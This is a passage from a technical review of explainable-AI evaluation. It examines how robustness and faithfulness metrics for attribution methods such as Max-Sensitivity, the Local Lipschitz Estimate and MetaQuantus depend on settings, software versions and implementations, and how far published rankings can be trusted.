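An unchanged ranking may not be a good sign. Kiourti and colleagues want a score that describes the attribution method regardless of how well the model is trained, but a ranking can stay the same for reasons unrelated to robustness. OSR does not rescale the explanations, so a method with small importance values will tend to score well on both networks. A constant explanation would still get a perfect 0. A method may also really be more stable on one model than on another, in which case the ranking ought to change.

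Matching the output does not fully separate the model from the method either. The photographs manipulated by Dombrowski and colleagues were close to the originals and produced almost exactly the same model outputs, so each pair would count as similar under the new definition. Their gradient explanations differed because of the model's curvature, but OSR would still count that difference against the attribution method. Matching only one logit is an even weaker condition, since the logits for other classes can change freely.

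As printed, the formula for training the network that generates the similar images penalises an image if its logit has fallen by less than the limit δ. The penalty disappears once the fall reaches δ. This pushes the network away from the similar outputs that the definition requires. The paper's sample images do stay within the limit, so the code may differ from the formula.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity as the correlation between the total importance of a set of pixels and the change in output when a baseline value replaces those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity, and the researchers ask whether robustness and fidelity trade off against each other.

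The choice of fidelity measure may account for part of the gap. Replacing an already black pixel with black changes nothing, however large its gradient. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give such a pixel zero importance, while SmoothGrad normally does not multiply by the input and can give it a high value. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the two kinds of explanation separately. However, gradient saliency normally omits the multiplication too, and it had higher fidelity than SmoothGrad. This is some evidence that smoothing itself reduced faithfulness, as Tan and Tian would predict.

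## How settings and implementations change the result

A faithfulness score can depend on the value that replaces a removed pixel, and robustness scores depend on similar choices, such as the noise range, normalisation and software package. Papers often omit these choices. A reader who learns only that one attribution method had the lower Max-Sensitivity can't tell whether a different method would have ranked first with other choices.

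### Hedström's thesis on the continuity test

Anna Hedström, the first author of the Quantus paper, studied this problem in a master's thesis on evaluating explanations, two years before the library appeared. Hedström presented the thesis on 8 June 2020, according to a notice from KTH, a Swedish university (*Master's thesis presentation in Computer Science 2020*, 2020). The thesis examines the continuity test, which checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

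According to Huang and colleagues, Hedström altered images by adding varying amounts of Gaussian noise, by rotating them, by shifting them, and by latent sampling, which creates variations of an image from a model's compressed representation of it. The distance measures included Lipschitz continuity and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples. The outcome depended on both the perturbation and the distance measure, and Hedström concluded that a particular combination can easily bias the test towards a desired result.

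The thesis also questioned whether researchers can directly compare changes in an explanation with changes in the model's output. The two have different units, and no rule determines how much a heatmap should change when a probability falls by ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues cite the thesis when they call for a more rigorous assessment of continuity, and they add that the continuity metrics in Quantus, Captum and several other toolkits still need to be verified.

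### A deliberate search for favourable settings

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) measured how far a researcher could change a comparison using only settings already common in the literature. All their results concern faithfulness. They name robustness metrics, which involve a choice of noise, as a subject for future work.

Their metric removes pixels in groups, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Removing important pixels first should make the output drop quickly, so lower is better. The researchers varied three settings:

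| Setting | Options | Base choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels removed per step | 14, 28 or 56 (ImageNet: 112, 224 or 448) | 28 (ImageNet: 224) |
| Replacement for the pixels | Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring | Uniform noise |
| Normalisation of the explanation | On or off | Off |

These options allow 18 combinations. The experiments compare gradient saliency, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 1,000 MNIST digits, 1,000 FashionMNIST clothing images, 500 small PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays and 100 ImageNet photographs. LeNet, a small network, classified the first three datasets, and ResNet-18 classified the photographs.

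On MNIST, changing one setting, from uniform noise to blurring, moved LRP from last place to first. With uniform noise, saliency scored 20.23, KernelSHAP 23.94 and LRP 25.19. With blurring, LRP scored 19.31, saliency 22.96 and KernelSHAP 24.87.

#### Improving one method's score

The first search looked for the settings that gave a single method its best score. Scores fell by between 66 and 82 percent, with the largest fall for saliency on PneumoniaMNIST, from 23.28 to 4.23. (Wickstrøm and colleagues describe improvements of up to 130 percent, but a score that can't be negative can't fall by more than 100 percent.)

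Part of each fall probably comes from how the area is calculated. Some MNIST scores in the paper exceed 50, which suggests that the area grows with the number of steps. Removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 would then halve the number of steps and roughly halve the score, even if the explanation stayed the same. Someone who compared a new method's tuned score with an older method's published score would see a large but meaningless improvement.

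#### Changing who wins

The second search used the same settings for all three methods and looked for settings that favoured a chosen one. The method with the best score in each case was:

| Dataset | Base settings | Settings chosen to favour LRP | Settings chosen to favour saliency | Settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
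| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

PneumoniaMNIST was the only dataset on which the search could make every method win, and two of those wins were narrow. KernelSHAP beat saliency by 19.55 to 19.95 (lower is better), and saliency beat KernelSHAP by 19.61 to 19.99. Gaps of 2 percent might reverse if the noise were drawn again. The paper also reports two base scores for KernelSHAP on FashionMNIST, 18.28 and 21.45, although the settings are the same. LRP scored 21.46, so KernelSHAP clearly beats it with the first score and practically ties with it with the second.

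The strongest evidence is therefore the MNIST result, where LRP went from 5 points behind saliency to more than 8 points ahead.

#### Ranking across many settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank. For each combination of settings, they rank the M attribution methods from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and divide by M. They then average these ranks over all the combinations. Lower is better here:

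| Attribution method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Saliency came last on every dataset, although it had won under the base settings on three of the four. On ImageNet it won all four comparisons in the earlier table, but its average rank is between second and third, so it must have lost under other combinations. The search optimises the gaps between scores, not the ranking, so it can miss a combination in which the favoured method wins narrowly. The table of winners may therefore understate how often a researcher could make LRP or KernelSHAP come first.

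LRP's small lead over KernelSHAP is less certain, because some of the published figures can't be right. The paper gives LRP's average rank on ImageNet as 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.00. With three methods, the only possible ranks are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so the ranks must vary to average 0.26. The three average ranks for PneumoniaMNIST should also add up to 1, but their sum is 0.91.

Averaging ranks makes it harder to benefit from one convenient setting, but the researcher still chooses which settings to include. Adding several that favour LRP would improve its average rank. The ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation rises quickly.

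For Max-Sensitivity, the amount of extra computation depends on which settings vary. Each extra noise range requires running the attribution method on a new set of noisy copies. Trying other normalisations or distances takes little computation if the user saves the perturbed explanations, because the attribution method, which takes most of the computation, doesn't have to run again.

#### Does the result carry over to robustness?

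Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that localisation metrics are harder to manipulate than faithfulness metrics because they usually have at most one setting, while faithfulness metrics have at least three. By that measure, Max-Sensitivity should be easy to manipulate. Its function signature in Quantus has ten parameters that can change the score, including the noise function, its two bounds, the number of samples and the two norms. The number of settings is only a rough guide, since some matter far more than others. Hedström's thesis gives more direct evidence that robustness metrics have the same problem.

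A second faithfulness study shows that more data would not always settle such disagreements. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) used Deletion, a metric much like the one above, to test more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' ranking changed considerably depending on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the removed pixels.

They also prove that the best method can change with the baseline, even for a linear model. If the baseline is zero, the best methods include gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. If the baseline adds uniform noise to the original value, the best are saliency and SmoothGrad.

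For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the choice of baseline changes which feature matters more. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ matters more, which agrees with gradient times input. Adding 0.5 to x₁ raises the output by 1.5 and adding 0.5 to x₂ raises it by 0.5, so x₁ matters more, which agrees with saliency. Both measurements are correct, and testing more inputs would not show which baseline to prefer.

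### Five versions of Max-Sensitivity

Results also vary between software packages, because they compute different quantities under the same or similar names. The table compares Quantus with three other libraries and with the version in the *FRInGe* paper, which introduces a method related to Integrated Gradients.

| Version | Noise | Samples | Normalisation before the comparison | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
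| Quantus, default values | ±0.2 if uniform | 200 | None | A norm the user can set, of an array the documentation does not specify |
| Captum | Uniform, ±0.02 | 10 | None | Norm of the original explanation |
| attribench | Uniform, range set by the user | Set by the user | Divides by the largest absolute value | None |
| MindSpore | Random, fixed in the code | 10 | None | Norm of the original explanation |
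| *FRInGe* | Uniform, ±0.02 | 10 | Scales to a Euclidean norm of 1 | Norm of the noise |

MindSpore's "Robustness" metric converts the largest relative change in the explanation, s, to 1/eˢ. A perfectly stable explanation therefore scores 1 instead of 0, and higher scores are better.

A small example shows that these scores aren't comparable. Suppose methods A and B both give an input the explanation (3, 4). After noise with a Euclidean norm of 0.02 is added to the input, A gives (3, 3) and B gives (3.9, 5.2). A's second feature loses a quarter of its importance, while both of B's values rise by 30 percent. The example uses one noisy copy and sets the denominator in Quantus to 1.

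| Version | Method A | Method B | More stable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus, default values | 1.00 | 1.50 | A |
| Quantus, normalisation on | 0.25 | 0 | B |
| Captum | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| attribench | 0.25 | 0 | B |
| MindSpore (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.74 | A |
| *FRInGe* | 7.09 | 0 | B |

The same change in method A's explanation produces scores from 0.20 to 7.09, depending on the version. The versions also differ in which method they rank as more stable, so converting the units would not make the results agree. Versions that normalise each explanation separately leave out B's overall increase, while the others count it. Quantus can produce either ranking, depending on its settings. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started* turns on normalisation and absolute values, and uses 10 samples and a bound of 0.1. These settings are very different from the defaults, and "Max-Sensitivity from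 Quantus" could refer to either.

The score from the *FRInGe* version also falls as images get larger, because it divides by the norm of the noise, which grows with the number of pixels. Two unrelated explanations with a norm of 1 and values of both signs are typically about 1.41 apart. With noise of ±0.02, they would score about 0.32 for a 224 by 224 colour image and about 0.24 for a 299 by 299 one, the usual input size for the Inception-v3 network. An explanation can therefore look more stable on Inception-v3 just because the images are larger.

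Comparisons on a single network avoid this problem. *FRInGe* compares its new method with Integrated Gradients on six networks separately, using 64 images for each. The new method had the lower median score on two networks and Integrated Gradients on the other four, so which method does better can depend on the network even when the metric settings are fixed.

#### Differences in the code

Some differences between implementations appear only in the code. When an explanation is all zeros, MindSpore and attribench return an undefined score. Captum instead replaces the norm of 0 with 1, so an attribution method that always returns zeros gets a perfect score.

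Colour images raise a similar problem because a gradient has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and many programs combine them into one before drawing a heatmap. MindSpore takes one value per pixel, while Captum compares all the values that the attribution method returns. If a pixel's values change from (1, −1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0), their sum stays at 0, so summing them hides the change. According to a comment in attribench's code, its Max-Sensitivity does not yet account for this aggregation, so the metric may score a different array from the one in the published heatmap.

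MindSpore also has a check meant to leave out noisy copies that change the model's output too much, but it can't detect a change because the code runs the model on the original image instead of the noisy copy. According to a comment in the code, the metric should draw new noise until the output has moved by less than 0.1 or it has made three attempts.

### Changes between versions of Quantus

Two runs with the same Quantus settings can give different results if they use different versions of the library. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms, version 0.3.0 changed the default normalisation function. The old default treated positive and negative values differently, while the new one divides every value by the largest absolute value.

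The change of default can affect whether a robustness metric detects any difference between explanations. In the loan example, the Integrated Gradients explanation changes from (6, −4, 0) to (6, −4.41, 0) when the debt rises from 2 to 2.1. The older default divides positive values by the largest positive value and negative values by the size of the most negative one. Both explanations become (1, −1, 0), so the distance between them is 0. With the newer default, they become (1, −0.667, 0) and (1, −0.735, 0), which are 0.068 apart.

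Quantus 0.4.2 changed the Max-Sensitivity code. The release notes list the change only as "Fixed issue in max_sensitivity.py", so it is unclear from them whether the fix affects scores. Someone comparing results from before and after that release would have to inspect the code or rerun the older experiment.

The release notes list several other changes that could affect old scores:

- Before version 0.2.0, users passed all settings in one list, and Quantus could overlook a misspelt name. The default value would then apply without the user noticing.
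- Version 0.2.2 corrected the indentation of the Local Lipschitz Estimate, and version 0.5.2 fixed an indentation bug in unnamed metrics. In Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats, so an error can change which samples count.
- Version 0.6.0 fixed a bug in the settings for the normalisation function. It also rewrote the correlation functions, which users can pass to robustness metrics.

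Even with a version number, "default settings" is not a sufficient description, because of the conflicting defaults in the documentation.

### What Quantus advises, and what a paper should report

Quantus' developers say in the *User guidelines* that the perturbation function, the normalisation, and the choice between signed and unsigned values usually have a significant influence on results. They also say that the metrics' original authors have not verified the implementations in Quantus, which are likely to differ from the originals. The original code is often unavailable, and some papers leave out the settings or even the mathematical definition.

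The disclaimers also warn that a metric may not measure the quality its name suggests, and that settings designed for image classification may not suit other tasks. They also point out that the robustness metrics require similar explanations for inputs that look similar to people, regardless of how the model represents them.

A poorly trained model can also make the evaluation unreliable. Retraining can change an explanation because the model itself has changed. For example, a model may use only one of two closely correlated features, then use the other after retraining. The explanations will then differ, although both may be correct. Differences between training runs are therefore not evidence that the attribution method is unstable.

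Including a random explanation as a control is one of the most useful recommendations. If every explanation has a norm of 1, random signed values should score about 1.41 on an undivided Max-Sensitivity. Taking absolute values lowers this to about 0.85 for normally distributed random values, because maps with only positive values are more similar to each other. A score of 0.8 could be much better than random with signed values but hardly better with absolute values. The control has to draw new values for every input, since a fixed random map would get a perfect score of 0.

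Together, the guidelines and the differences between implementations suggest that a paper should report:

- the version of the software, and the attribution method's own settings, such as the baseline and number of points for Integrated Gradients
- the model, its accuracy and the scale of its inputs
- the type and range of the noise, and the number of samples
- the class that the explanations concern, and whether their values are signed, normalised or combined across colour channels
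- the comparison function, both norms and the array in the denominator
- the treatment of inputs whose predicted class changed, and the number of inputs left
- the score of a random control, and the method ranking under several other reasonable settings

The last item matters because a researcher can try 18 combinations, pick the most favourable and report only that one in full detail. Choosing the settings before seeing any scores would prevent this. Where that is impractical, varying one setting at a time at least shows readers how much the ranking depends on each choice. Quantus presents this kind of analysis as one of the library's main uses.

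## Whether the metrics are reliable and agree with each other

A researcher who fixes every setting in advance can still get a misleading ranking, because the metric itself may be unreliable. Correct explanations are rarely available for comparison, so meta-evaluation (the testing of evaluation metrics) relies on situations where a sound metric should behave predictably.

### Small changes and disruptive ones

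Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, use two such situations. If a change to the input or the model is so small that the predicted class stays the same, a metric's scores and its ranking of attribution methods should hardly move. If a change is disruptive enough to alter the predicted class, the scores should clearly change. Their library, MetaQuantus, tests a metric as follows:

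1. Use the metric to score L attribution methods on N inputs.
2. Make a minor change, compute new explanations and score them. Repeat this K times (five in the main experiments).
3. Do the same with disruptive changes.
4. Measure how far the scores and rankings moved in each case.

The test has an input version and a model version. For images, the input version adds uniform noise of ±0.001 as the minor change and noise between 0 and 1 as the disruptive one. The model version multiplies each weight by a random number with a mean of 1. This number stays very close to 1 for the minor change and varies widely for the disruptive one. The test's noise is separate from any noise that a robustness metric itself adds.

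The first measure, intra-consistency, compares the original scores q with the new scores q'_k for one attribution method:

$$\mathrm{IAC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(q,q'_k).$$

Here p is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores have shifted systematically in one direction. A high value suggests they have not, which is the desired result after a minor change. After a disruptive change, MetaQuantus uses 1 − IAC instead, so that a higher value is always better.

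The second measure, inter-consistency, is a simple proportion:

$$\mathrm{IEC}=\frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L}U_{ij}.$$

After a minor change, U is 1 if method j keeps its rank on input i and 0 otherwise. If three methods go from first, second and third to first, third and second, only one of them keeps its rank, so the input contributes one third. After a disruptive change, U is 1 if the method's score gets worse.

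The combined score, called meta-consistency or MC, is the average of the four results:

$$\mathrm{MC}=\tfrac14\big(\mathrm{IAC}_{\text{minor}}+(1-\mathrm{IAC}_{\text{disruptive}})+\mathrm{IEC}_{\text{minor}}+\mathrm{IEC}_{\text{disruptive}}\big).$$

MC runs from 0 to 1, but the useful range is much narrower. Hedström and colleagues checked their framework with a fake metric whose scores never change. It passes both tests for minor changes and fails both tests for disruptive ones, so its MC is 0.5. A metric that returned random numbers would score about 0.46 when ranking three methods.

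A metric that samples its own noise also cannot reach a perfect MC of 1. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so the metric's expected MC is at most about 0.875, even if it is otherwise perfect.

### Results for Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five Quantus categories. These are the MC scores of the two robustness metrics, averaged over the input and model versions of the test:

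| Dataset | Max-Sensitivity | Local Lipschitz Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.649 | 0.741 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.639 | 0.710 |
| MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds | 0.637 | 0.697 |
| ImageNet | 0.610 | 0.615 |

All eight scores are above the 0.5 of the fake metric, but on ImageNet not by much. The separate results show why:

| ImageNet result | Max-Sensitivity, input | Max-Sensitivity, model | Local Lipschitz, input | Local Lipschitz, model |
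|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stay similar after a minor change | 0.507 | 0.454 | 0.565 | 0.498 |
| Scores differ after a disruptive change | 0.593 | 1.000 | 0.630 | 0.485 |
| Ranks stay the same after a minor change | 0.938 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.895 |
| Scores get worse after a disruptive change | 0.446 | 0.023 | 0.431 | 0.498 |

The values near 0.5 in the first row are what chance differences would produce, so they are not a concern. The third row is the strongest evidence for the metrics, because around nine in ten ranks stayed the same after a minor change, but that experiment ranked only three attribution methods. With six methods on MNIST, about 80 percent of ranks stayed the same for Max-Sensitivity and 74 percent for the Local Lipschitz Estimate.

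The 0.023 in the last row means that disrupting the model's weights almost always improved Max-Sensitivity. On the three smaller datasets, the score got worse in at most 8 percent of cases. The fault may lie in the test's assumption that the score should get worse, rather than in the metric, since the definition of robustness doesn't require a disrupted model to have less stable explanations. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that they do not expect this part of the score to come close to 1.

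When the weights were scrambled, the Local Lipschitz Estimate got worse in 66 to 79 percent of cases on the smaller datasets. The formulas do not explain why this result differs from that of Max-Sensitivity. Scrambling the weights does not change the divisor in either formula, so a difference in the metrics' noise settings is a more likely cause. The paper defines Max-Sensitivity with the norm of the original input as its divisor, which suggests an answer to the question that the Quantus documentation leaves open about `norm_denominator`.

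Across the four datasets, the robustness and randomisation categories had the highest average MC. Faithfulness metrics varied more. On ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.698, better than both robustness metrics, while Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.480. Its four input results were 0.518, 0.550, 0.342 and 0.470, close to the 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5 that random numbers would give. If a robustness metric disagreed with Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet images, the disagreement would therefore mean little.

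### A reliable metric can measure the wrong thing

MetaQuantus tests whether a metric behaves consistently (reliability). Hedström and colleagues warn that this does not show that the metric measures what it is supposed to (validity).

A metric could even get an excellent MC without using the explanations. It could take the model's confidence in the class originally predicted, round it to one decimal place, and add a bonus of 0.3 for Integrated Gradients and 0.1 for saliency, with higher scores being better. Noise of ±0.001 would leave nearly every rounded confidence unchanged, so the scores and ranks would stay the same. A disruptive change alters the predicted class and so normally lowers the confidence in the original one, which would make the scores worse. The MC would be close to 1, although the bonuses alone determine which method ranks highest.

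Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used Quantus to score five attribution methods on 1,024 test images from each of three collections of satellite and aerial images. They included a control that assigns every pixel a random value between 0 and 1. They also ran MetaQuantus on ten metrics. The Local Lipschitz Estimate had the highest MC (0.79), followed by Avg-Sensitivity (0.68).

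The table averages the published scores over the three collections. Klotz and colleagues present every score so that higher is better. IROF measures faithfulness by removing the most important segments of an image and recording how quickly the model's confidence falls.

| | Avg-Sensitivity | Local Lipschitz Estimate | Faithfulness Estimate | IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
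| Grad-CAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Random values | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| *MC of the metric* | *0.68* | *0.79* | *0.56* | *0.60* |

Avg-Sensitivity ranked random values above every real method on two of the three collections, and third on the other. The two faithfulness metrics ranked random values last on all three, although MetaQuantus rated both metrics as less reliable than Avg-Sensitivity. A user who chose a metric by its MC would therefore choose Avg-Sensitivity over the faithfulness metrics, even though it fails this basic check and they pass. The Local Lipschitz Estimate did better than Avg-Sensitivity, but it still ranked random values above LIME on every collection.

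Klotz and colleagues suggest that random values do well on Avg-Sensitivity because a large random sample stays fairly stable on average, while the Local Lipschitz Estimate takes the maximum. This is unconvincing because Avg-Sensitivity averages the distances between pairs of explanations, not the explanations themselves. Two unrelated random maps differ by about 71 percent of their norm, and with thousands of pixels, nearly every pair is about that far apart, so the average and maximum distances should be almost equal. The rescaling of the scores or the metrics' settings are more likely reasons.

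The two robustness metrics also give opposite results for DeepLIFT. On every collection, it was the most stable method by the Local Lipschitz Estimate and the least stable by Avg-Sensitivity.

### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A control explanation made of random values also helps researchers interpret scores. A faithfulness score of 0.4 may be excellent for one image and mediocre for another, depending on what other explanations of the same prediction would score. Researchers often subtract the score of a random explanation, but a single random explanation may be unusually good or bad.

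Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose subtracting the score of the opposite explanation instead. The inverse keeps the same importance values but reverses their order, so the most important feature gets the lowest value, the second most important gets the second lowest, and so on. If Ψ is the metric, the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is

$$\mathrm{QGE}=\Psi(e)-\Psi(e^{\mathrm{inv}}).$$

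In the loan example, Integrated Gradients gives income, debt and age the values (6, −4, 0), so the inverse is (−4, 6, 0). Setting income to zero lowers the applicant's score by 6, setting debt to zero raises it by 4, and setting age to zero leaves it unchanged. A metric that correlates importance values with these drops, counting a rise as a negative drop, gives the original explanation 1 and the inverse −0.97, so the QGE is 1.97. A QGE near zero would mean the explanation's order is no better than its reverse.

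Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested QGE on two small tabular datasets, where they could score every possible order of the features (3,628,800 orders for ten features and 362,880 for nine). When a higher metric score is better, QGE should be larger for explanations with better original scores. The Kendall correlation between QGE and the original faithfulness score was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.74 on the other. Comparisons with random explanations matched this only when more than six of them were averaged, while QGE needs only one extra evaluation. On larger datasets, QGE raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.21 compared with subtracting one random score. It hardly helped with Faithfulness Correlation, which the researchers attribute to that metric's instability.

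The comparison is less favourable to QGE when a user ranks several methods on the same input. Subtracting the score of one *shared* random explanation from each method's score would not change their order. The random comparison in the experiments did change the order, so the researchers must have drawn new random explanations for different candidates.

#### Does it suit robustness metrics?

Quantus includes QGE, and Eiras-Franco and colleagues state that it can be computed for robustness metrics. They did not test it on those metrics, because they evaluate the attribution method by running it again on a perturbed input, and a stand-alone random explanation has no method to run.

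The arithmetic suggests that QGE would be of little use. When debt rises from 2 to 2.1, gradient saliency changes from (2, 4, 0) to (2, 4.2, 0). The inverses are (2, 0, 4) and (2, 0, 4.2). Both pairs are 0.2 apart, so the gap is zero. The same is true whenever a perturbation leaves the order of the features unchanged, because reversing both explanations moves the same differences to other positions:

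$$\|e^{\mathrm{inv}}(x)-e^{\mathrm{inv}}(x')\|=\|e(x)-e(x')\| .$$

A very stable explanation and a fairly unstable one would then both get a QGE of zero. The paper also offers a quicker inverse that flips every sign. With signed values and Euclidean distance, that version always gives zero.

Inverting only e(x) and comparing it with the ordinary e(x') would produce a gap, but that gap would mostly measure how widely the importance values are spread. QGE works for faithfulness and localisation because those metrics depend on which features have high values, whereas most robustness metrics depend only on how much the values change.

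### Six robustness metrics, three different rankings

DeepLIFT's contradictory scores raise the question of how often robustness metrics disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest comparison so far, the LATEC benchmark. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. It uses three datasets and three model architectures for each kind of data, for a total of 7,560 combinations, 326,790 explanations and 378,000 scores.

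For each explanation method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks it received from metrics in the same category varied significantly less than random ranks. On images, they did in most cases for KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. For Occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, they did in only about 27 percent of cases. The dataset and architecture had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

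These are some of the image ranks on the benchmark's six robustness metrics, where 1 is the most stable of 17 methods. "Relative" refers to the relative stability scores for the input, output and hidden representation.

| Attribution method | Local Lipschitz | Max-Sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
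| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Raw attention | 10 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 14.5 |

On images, the six metrics produce about three different rankings of the 17 explanation methods. Across all 17 ranks, the Spearman correlation is 0.94 between the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity, and 0.995 between any two of the three relative stability scores. But the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Relative Input Stability correlate at −0.04, and Continuity correlates negatively with both. On the three-dimensional scans, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first of 17 on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and last on all three relative stability scores.

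#### Why the groups form

The formulas largely explain the agreement within each group. The Local Lipschitz Estimate differs from Max-Sensitivity in dividing by the distance the input moves, and random noise moves an input with many features almost the same distance each time. If both metrics use the same noise, the same normalisation and the Euclidean norm, they should therefore rank methods on a given image almost identically. The three relative scores share a numerator, and their denominators do not depend on the attribution method.

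The relative scores may disagree with the others because they are very sensitive to importance values near zero. On images, layer-wise relevance propagation had the sparsest explanations of the 17 methods and ranked 15th on every relative score, while Expected Gradients had the least sparse explanations and ranked first. The correlation between sparsity rank and Relative Input Stability rank across all the methods is about −0.58. LIME and KernelSHAP do not fit this pattern, so sparsity cannot fully account for the rankings, but Expected Gradients may rank first partly because it rarely produces values near zero.

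#### Counting the evidence

A standard formula estimates how many independent measurements k correlated ones are worth, if their average correlation is r:

$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

The three relative scores have a correlation of r = 0.995, which makes them equivalent to 1.003 independent scores. Running all three therefore provides hardly more evidence about the ranking than running one. Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate together are equivalent to 1.03 independent scores.

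The full list of eight robustness metrics in Quantus also includes Avg-Sensitivity, which reuses the distances of Max-Sensitivity, and Consistency, which measures a form of faithfulness rather than robustness. If a new method is reported to win on six of the eight, it may have done better on only two distinct properties, each counted three times. A faulty explanation function, badly scaled inputs or a poorly trained model would also cause errors in all eight metrics.

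Related metrics can still disagree, as Avg-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate did in the remote sensing benchmark. When two metrics should rank attribution methods nearly the same way but do not, there is good reason to check the noise ranges, normalisation and rescaling before drawing conclusions about the methods.

### Whether faithfulness metrics favour the same methods

In LATEC, the robustness and faithfulness rankings on images agree about the best and worst methods. Expected Gradients ranked near the top on both, and LIME and KernelSHAP near the bottom. Attention methods, which read importance from a transformer's attention weights, did well on average robustness for most kinds of data, but their ranks on individual faithfulness metrics were either very high or very low. Klein and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad did not substantially improve either robustness or faithfulness,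 whereas Yeh and colleagues had found large gains in stability.

The metrics partly agreed in the remote sensing benchmark. DeepLIFT came first on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and tied with Grad-CAM for first on IROF. The Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates importance values with the effect of removing pixels, favoured Occlusion, but Occlusion was clearly less stable than the top three methods on the Local Lipschitz Estimate.

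On tables, the two categories gave almost opposite results. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the model's output. They used 32 datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They grouped the results by ten levels of model accuracy and by whether all three models had classified the samples correctly or all three had been wrong. This is how often each method had the best average score in the resulting 20 groups:

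| Quantus metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Sensitivity | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Avg-Sensitivity | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0 | 0 | 20 |

LIME was the most stable method on Max-Sensitivity in all 20 groups and the least faithful in 19 of them. Its settings may have contributed to both results. Pereira and colleagues gave substantial weight only to altered copies very close to the original, and used ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero. If little useful data remains after the weighting, the coefficients will be small, which improves robustness scores computed without normalisation.

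Feature Ablation's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the Faithfulness Estimate replaces features and measures the change in output, which is almost exactly how Feature Ablation produces its explanations. Pereira and colleagues make the same point. On Selectivity, another faithfulness metric, the three methods were nearly equal in most groups.

The robustness columns also have problems. With noise bounds of 0.01 and 0.05, Quantus would only have raised the input values. In several groups, LIME's Max-Sensitivity is lower than its Avg-Sensitivity, for example 0.360 compared with 0.438. A maximum cannot be lower than the average of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have used different samples or settings.

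LIME's results also show that a robustness ranking may transfer poorly between kinds of data. LIME was the most stable of three methods on tabular data, but in LATEC it ranked 16th of 17 on images for both the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity. On satellite and aerial images, it ranked last on the Local Lipschitz Estimate.

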